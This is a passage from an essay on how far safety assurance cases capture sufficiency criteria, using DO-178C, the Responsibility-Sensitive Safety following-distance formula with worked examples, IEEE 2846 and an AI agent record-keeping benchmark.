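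An earlier attempt by the MITRE Corporation shows why they needed such rules. MITRE turned the chapters of the previous edition into claims, under a top claim that developers had taken the document's considerations into account. Anyone could do the same with any instruction book, so recasting a document as an assurance case can add almost nothing. It is informative only if the case captures why meeting the objectives should produce safe software.

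For Level D, the least critical level with objectives, Holloway and Graydon's main argument looks roughly like this:

- Claim: the software performs its intended function at an acceptable level of safety.
  - Context: aviation regulations define "acceptable level of safety".
  - Assumption: a separate safety process has given the software valid and sufficient requirements.
  - First premise: the software's high-level requirements are a satisfactory refinement of those system requirements.
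  - Second premise: the finished code is a satisfactory refinement of the high-level requirements.

A second argument, the "confidence argument", gives reasons to trust the evidence for the first. It covers planning, quality assurance, control of document versions and the thoroughness of the tests, including structural coverage. In the reconstruction, everything that Level A adds to Level B belongs to the confidence argument. Developers of Level A software have to provide stronger grounds for believing the same claim about the code. Structural coverage is thus an evidence criterion, and the acceptance criterion comes from the aviation regulations.

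Holloway and Graydon also looked for "warrants", explanations of why the premises are enough to support a conclusion. In many places neither DO-178C nor its official companion document gives one. For the first premise, Holloway and Graydon could write only that showing compliance, accuracy, consistency and traceability "is sufficient for Level D software". The committee that wrote DO-178C had tried to produce a full rationale. Its members agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary, but agreed little on the reasons and even less on why each objective belongs to a particular level.

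DO-178C can therefore be put in the form of an assurance case, but it lacks the content of one. Engineers on a committee chose its objectives, presumably from experience, and Holloway and Graydon, two experts in assurance cases, could not work out afterwards why those objectives are enough. They do not claim that their reconstruction is the only possible one, so someone else might find better reasons, but would have to look beyond the standard's text.

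#### What DO-178C takes from outside

It is usually invalid to infer that software is safe because it is correct, as the Warsaw accident shows. Holloway and Graydon accept this inference for aircraft because a separate safety process supplies the requirements. If that process eventually identifies everything the software must do for safety, software that meets the requirements is safe. They add that the standard's text obscures this dependence so much that some of the standard's critics seem unaware of it.

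The safety process also chooses the level, and nothing in DO-178C would reveal a wrong choice. If the process wrongly assigns a flight-critical program to Level D, the developers have far fewer objectives to meet and are more likely to miss a dangerous error.

The assumption about requirements serves the same purpose as A1.1 in AMLAS. Information also passes upwards, as it does in AMLAS, because developers must tell the safety assessors about any requirement they add. Holloway and Graydon warn that DO-178C alone would not be enough for a community whose software developers write their own requirements. They also doubt that the two processes can stay separate as aircraft depend on software for more of their functions.

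### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a formula for the safe distance

Mobileye's approach is closer to a discipline that defines safety for itself. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted an alternative to proving safety by counting miles. They put the fatal accident rate for human drivers at one per million hours of driving, and assume that society will accept self-driving cars only if their rate is a thousand times lower. Demonstrating that lower rate by driving would take about 30 billion miles.

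They propose instead to define careful driving mathematically and prove that the car drives that way. Their definition, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), interprets the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. It consists of five rules, such as "Right-of-way is given, not taken." The simplest rule is not to hit anyone from behind, and it leads to a formula for the safe distance:

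*d* = *v*<sub>r</sub>*ρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v*<sub>r</sub> + *aρ*)² / (2*b*<sub>r</sub>) − *v*<sub>f</sub>² / (2*b*<sub>f</sub>)

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The symbols are:

- *v*<sub>r</sub> and *v*<sub>f</sub>: the speeds of the rear car and the front car.
- *ρ*: the rear car's response time.
- *a*: the most that the rear car may accelerate during its response time.
- *b*<sub>r</sub>: the least that the rear car will brake afterwards.
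- *b*<sub>f</sub>: the most that the front car is assumed to brake.

Suppose both cars travel at 20 metres a second, the response time is one second, *a* is 2 m/s², *b*<sub>f</sub> is 8 m/s² and *b*<sub>r</sub> is 4 m/s².

1. During the response time the rear car covers 20 × 1 + ½ × 2 × 1² = 21 metres, and speeds up to 22 metres a second.
2. It then brakes to a stop in 22² / (2 × 4) = 60.5 metres.
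3. Meanwhile the front car stops in 20² / (2 × 8) = 25 metres.
4. The safe distance is 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres.

If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, it stops in about 40.3 metres after its response time, and the safe distance falls to 36.3 metres.

#### The proof

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a situation dangerous when the distance is shorter than the formula allows. As soon as the situation becomes dangerous, the rear car must respond properly. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at no less than *b*<sub>r</sub> until the distance is safe again or it has stopped. If it stops while the situation is still dangerous, it must wait.

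They prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. The rear car starts to drive only when the distance is safe. Any later danger begins when the distance falls to the safe minimum, which is long enough for the proper response to prevent a collision. The danger ends when the distance is safe again or when the rear car has stopped to wait for a safe distance, so the same reasoning applies to every later danger. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a later check of such reasoning with KeYmaera X, a program for proving properties of systems that combine software decisions with physical motion. The check proves that cars that follow RSS do not collide along the direction of travel, and the proof also applies to code generated from the model.

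We can easily write RSS as an assurance case. The claim is that the car will not run into the car in front, the proof is the argument, the limits on braking are assumptions, and brake tests are part of the evidence. But the formula comes from mechanics and an interpretation of the law, and no rule about how to build an assurance case would have produced it.

#### Who chooses the numbers?

The formula is exact, but someone must choose the response time, the acceleration and the two braking rates before it can give a distance. The table uses the same response time and acceleration as before, and adds roughly how many 4.5-metre cars could pass along one lane in an hour at these distances.

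| Hardest braking assumed for the front car | Braking required of the rear car | Safe distance | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 36.3 m | 1,760 |
| 8 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 56.5 m | 1,180 |
| 10 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 61.5 m | 1,090 |
| No limit (it stops dead) | 4 m/s² | 81.5 m | 840 |

If the rear car follows at 56.5 metres and the front car brakes at 10 m/s², harder than assumed, the rear car can still hit it at about 23 km/h. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that the proof no longer holds in such cases and that there may be an accident. A high limit makes such cases rarer, but the car then drives so defensively that it holds up traffic. They conclude that regulation should determine the values, because the values define what every driver may assume about other people on the road.

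*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which translates RSS into a logic of obligations and permissions, takes a similar view of the approach as a whole. It treats the line RSS draws between acceptable assertive driving and unacceptable aggressive driving as social, because that line depends on what a particular society accepts.

IEEE, a professional body for engineers, has since written a standard on such assumptions, IEEE 2846. In slides from January 2022, three months before the standard was published, IEEE (2022) described it as the only standard for automated vehicles to provide "a framework for acceptable risk". For each of several traffic situations, the draft listed the quantities that a developer must limit. When a car follows another vehicle, for example, the developer must assume that the braking of the vehicle ahead stays below some maximum, which the slides gave as a symbol without a number.

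The slides report only two numbers of this kind from regulations. A German rule let developers assume that vehicles in front brake at no more than 10 m/s². A United Nations rule on automated lane keeping treated any braking demand above 5 m/s² as an emergency manoeuvre.

IEEE 2846 covers behaviour that is "reasonably foreseeable", meaning technically possible and happening at a credible or measurable rate. Someone still has to decide how rare a dash into the road must be before a car may ignore it. The working group's review of research included average walking speeds of 1.5 to 1.9 metres a second at crossings, and maximum speeds for jaywalkers of 4.6 metres a second in one source and 12.4 in others. The highest figure is about the top speed of the fastest sprinter on record. A person 4 metres from the car's path would reach it in just over two seconds at 1.9 metres a second, and in a third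 of a second at 12.4. Cars that had to allow for the higher speed could hardly drive past a pavement.

IEEE's *WG*, the working group's web page, describes the published standard as a minimum set of assumptions that does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion document, IEEE 3321, helps developers find suitable values and, according to IEEE (2024), covers how to validate the chosen assumptions by analysing how the safety model behaves with them. Developers consider the values against "performance targets of interest", so they need a target before they can tell whether a value is good enough. Mobileye, IEEE and the regulators each supply part of the criterion, and the part about acceptable risk does not come from the formula.

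### DEMM-Bench: when are records good enough?

A criterion can also concern evidence alone. AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, leave behind logs, signed permissions and other records. *DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, 2026) tests whether such records are sufficient to answer questions about a particular decision. Its motivating example is an incident reported in December 2025, in which the coding tool Antigravity wiped a D drive. The damage was plain, but investigators of such an incident still have to establish who acted, under what authority and on what basis.

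The benchmark covers eight properties of a decision: who acted, on whose authority, what the action was, which policy applied, what the agent based its decision on, which data and tools it touched, which versions of the model and tools it used, and how strongly the records verify all this. The records are sufficient only if they establish every property that the investigator's question requires. Suppose an agent deletes a folder, and a signed log records the time, the command and the agent's identity. The log shows who deleted the folder but not who approved the deletion, however good the signature is. Solozobov uses the term "container fallacy" for accepting a record as sufficient merely because it exists.

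He built 64 artificial cases, and removed or contradicted evidence in most of them according to fixed rules. He then compared several ways of judging the records:

| Method | Cases in which it wrongly accepted the records |
|---|---|
| Accept if there is a trace of the agent's activity | 75% |
| Accept if the records fit a valid data format | 75% |
| Accept if there is a ledger entry | 50% |
| Check each property separately | 0% |

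The last result is less impressive than it looks, because a method that rejected all records would also score 0%. Solozobov reports that the property checker's mean accuracy was only 56.25%. The correct answers come from his own rules for constructing the cases, not from human judges, so the benchmark tests whether a method detects what he defines as a gap. He acknowledges that success on it would not establish legal adequacy or operational safety, and that artificial cases cannot show how often such gaps occur in practice.

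Solozobov describes DEMM-Bench as a scoring method inside the structure of an assurance case, not a replacement for it. An assurance case covers the properties of a whole system, while DEMM-Bench scores only the link between a decision's records and a claim about that decision. The eight properties come from his earlier work on decision records, not from assurance-case notation.

The method does not specify what an agent ought to do. If an agent deletes a hospital's patient records with full approval, under a policy that allows it, and every step is in the log, the evidence is sufficient even though the deletion endangers patients. The hospital has to supply the requirement that the agent must not delete those records.

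Scoring evidence by itself is also risky. *Software Evidence in the Aviation Domain* (Holloway, 2015) warned of the "grave dangers" of emphasising evidence over argument. Graydon and Holloway obtained implausible results from 12 methods of calculating confidence, and Rushby blames a similar mistake. In his interpretation, those methods treat an assurance case as a collection of evidence and ignore its logic. DEMM-Bench avoids part of the problem because it tests whether a record supports a specific statement. It does not test the rest of the argument, from a well-documented decision to a safe system.

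The three cases give the same pattern of answers, for different reasons:

| | DO-178C | RSS | DEMM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can engineers write it as an assurance case? | Yes, though many of the reasons are missing | Yes, with the proof as the argument | Yes, as one link in a larger case |
| Where do its criteria come from? | A committee of aviation specialists | Mechanics and the duty of care | Solozobov's model of decision records |
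| What must still come from outside? | The system requirements and the software level | The limits on behaviour and the acceptable rate of accidents | The questions that matter and the rules for the agent's conduct |

### A dilemma for self-supplied criteria

Three cases cannot show that every discipline is like this, but there is a more general argument. For any criterion that a discipline supplies for itself, a reviewer can ask why meeting it is enough. If the answer appeals to something else, such as crash records, the laws of motion or a decision by Parliament, it is one more premise that the reviewer can challenge like any other part of an assurance case. If the only answer is that the discipline defines "enough" this way, the criterion is justified only by itself, and GSN does not allow a goal to support itself.

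Suppose a committee adopts RSS and assumes that front cars never brake harder than 5 m/s². With the rear car braking at 4 m/s² and the other values as before, the formula gives a safe distance of 41.5 metres. The proof is as valid as it was for 56.5 metres. But if a front car brakes at 8 m/s², the car behind can hit it at about 39 km/h. To defend the 41.5 metres, the committee could produce measurements of how hard people brake, and reviewers could then ask where and when they were taken. If the committee replied only that the formula defines the safe distance, it could defend any distance the same way.

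#### The reply from proof

The best reply is that a discipline may define the property it guarantees. A programmer can prove that a program sorts any list of names alphabetically without showing that anybody needs a sorted list, and her proof is not circular. RSS similarly guarantees that the rear car will not hit the front car if the front car brakes no harder than the limit and the rear car responds as the rules require. A reader can accept this without believing that a limit of 5 m/s² is realistic.

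This reply succeeds for a conditional claim. It also shows that a discipline can contribute something an ordinary assurance case lacks, since most steps in an assurance case only give good reasons for a conclusion, while this proof leaves no room for exceptions within its assumptions. But a carmaker wants to claim that the car is safe enough to sell, and the conditional claim leads there only with several further premises:

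- Front cars rarely or never brake harder than the limit.
- The car can brake as hard as the formula requires. If worn brakes manage only 3 m/s² instead of 4, the car needs 76.7 metres instead of 56.5.
- The sensors find the car in front and measure its distance and speed well enough. IEEE 2846 leaves perception errors out, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues deal with them in a separate part of their model.
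- The accidents that RSS does not prevent are few enough to accept. A car in the middle lane of a busy motorway can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore aim for a car that never causes an accident, but a passenger can be just as badly hurt when another driver is to blame.

These premises connect the property to harm. In Jackson's terms, most are domain knowledge about the environment, and the last requires a judgement about acceptable risk. Tan makes the corresponding point about formal checks, which is that when an authorised person approves a formal version of a requirement, the approval records a decision but does not prove that the formal version captures what people wanted.

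Nobody could prove a property as broad as the absence of harm, for example that nobody will die in an accident with the car, although a discipline that proved it would need no further premise to connect the property to harm. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that, because of other drivers, a car can be absolutely safe only if it stays in the car park. They could prove their theorem because they chose a narrower property, but the narrower the property, the more the safety argument depends on premises that connect it to harm.

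An authority such as a parliament could also adopt the formula with particular values, so that any car that met it would be safe enough in law. The law could not stop front cars from braking harder than the chosen value. Here too the requirement would come from outside, because the parliament is not part of the discipline.

The same applies to the thresholds that AI developers set for themselves. OpenAI can define "High" capability as it likes and then determine whether a model has reached it. But to claim that its safeguards for such a model are enough, it also needs reasons that connect the definition and the safeguards to the harm people would suffer.

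### What a notation leaves to the discipline

A discipline that supplies its own sufficiency criteria is more than an assurance case, because it supplies content that the notation lacks. GSN has a shape for a claim and another for an assumption, but it contains no braking rate, coverage objective or list of properties that a decision record should have. An engineer could draw an equally well-structured case for a distance of 41.5 metres or 56.5 metres. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, treat "how much" confidence an assurance case provides as a further question. Adler and Kläs point to the same gap when they complain that AMLAS does not define "sufficiently safe".

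On this view, the discipline supplies the substance of the assurance case. The safe distance came from mechanics, and aviation engineers decided which tests to demand for critical code. Almost any careful practice can be written as an assurance case, so we learn little about a practice by showing that it can be. This is a strong objection to the claim that a discipline is redundant if its work can be put in that form.

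The notation is still useful for exposing gaps in an argument. DO-178C and its predecessors had been in use for decades when Holloway and Graydon wrote out the argument. Their reconstruction showed how many of the reasons were missing and how much depended on a separate safety process. Reviewers could then see where to ask for the missing reasons, although the reconstruction could not supply them. Holloway and Graydon also found that nobody can fully judge the argument without evidence from a real project, because the strength of each step depends on that evidence.

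Holloway and Graydon thought aviation could probably replace the list of objectives with an approach based on assurance cases. The FAA was already exploring one, in which developers would argue that their systems have a few broad properties. Tan names these "overarching properties" as intent, correctness and innocuity, and notes that the report presenting them is not official guidance. Such an approach would give developers more freedom, but they would have to justify matters previously specified in the list, including how much testing is enough.

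Developers of ML components are already in that position, because they have no list with a comparable track record. Locherer and colleagues argue that complying with prescribed rules is not enough for AI, and that developers must show that their chosen technology is sufficient for its particular use. They also want indicators that show, while the system is in use, whether the claims in its assurance case still hold.

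In one example, an indicator for a person detector raises an alarm if the detector misses somebody in more than a set number of successive images, such as five. The assurance case can record this limit and its purpose. Perception specialists can work out how to count the misses, which is hard when the system cannot detect its own misses. But the right number depends on the vehicle. At ten images a second, five misses last half a second, and a car moving at 20 metres a second travels 10 metres in that time. The engineers responsible for the car's brakes have to determine whether it can still stop in time after travelling those 10 metres.
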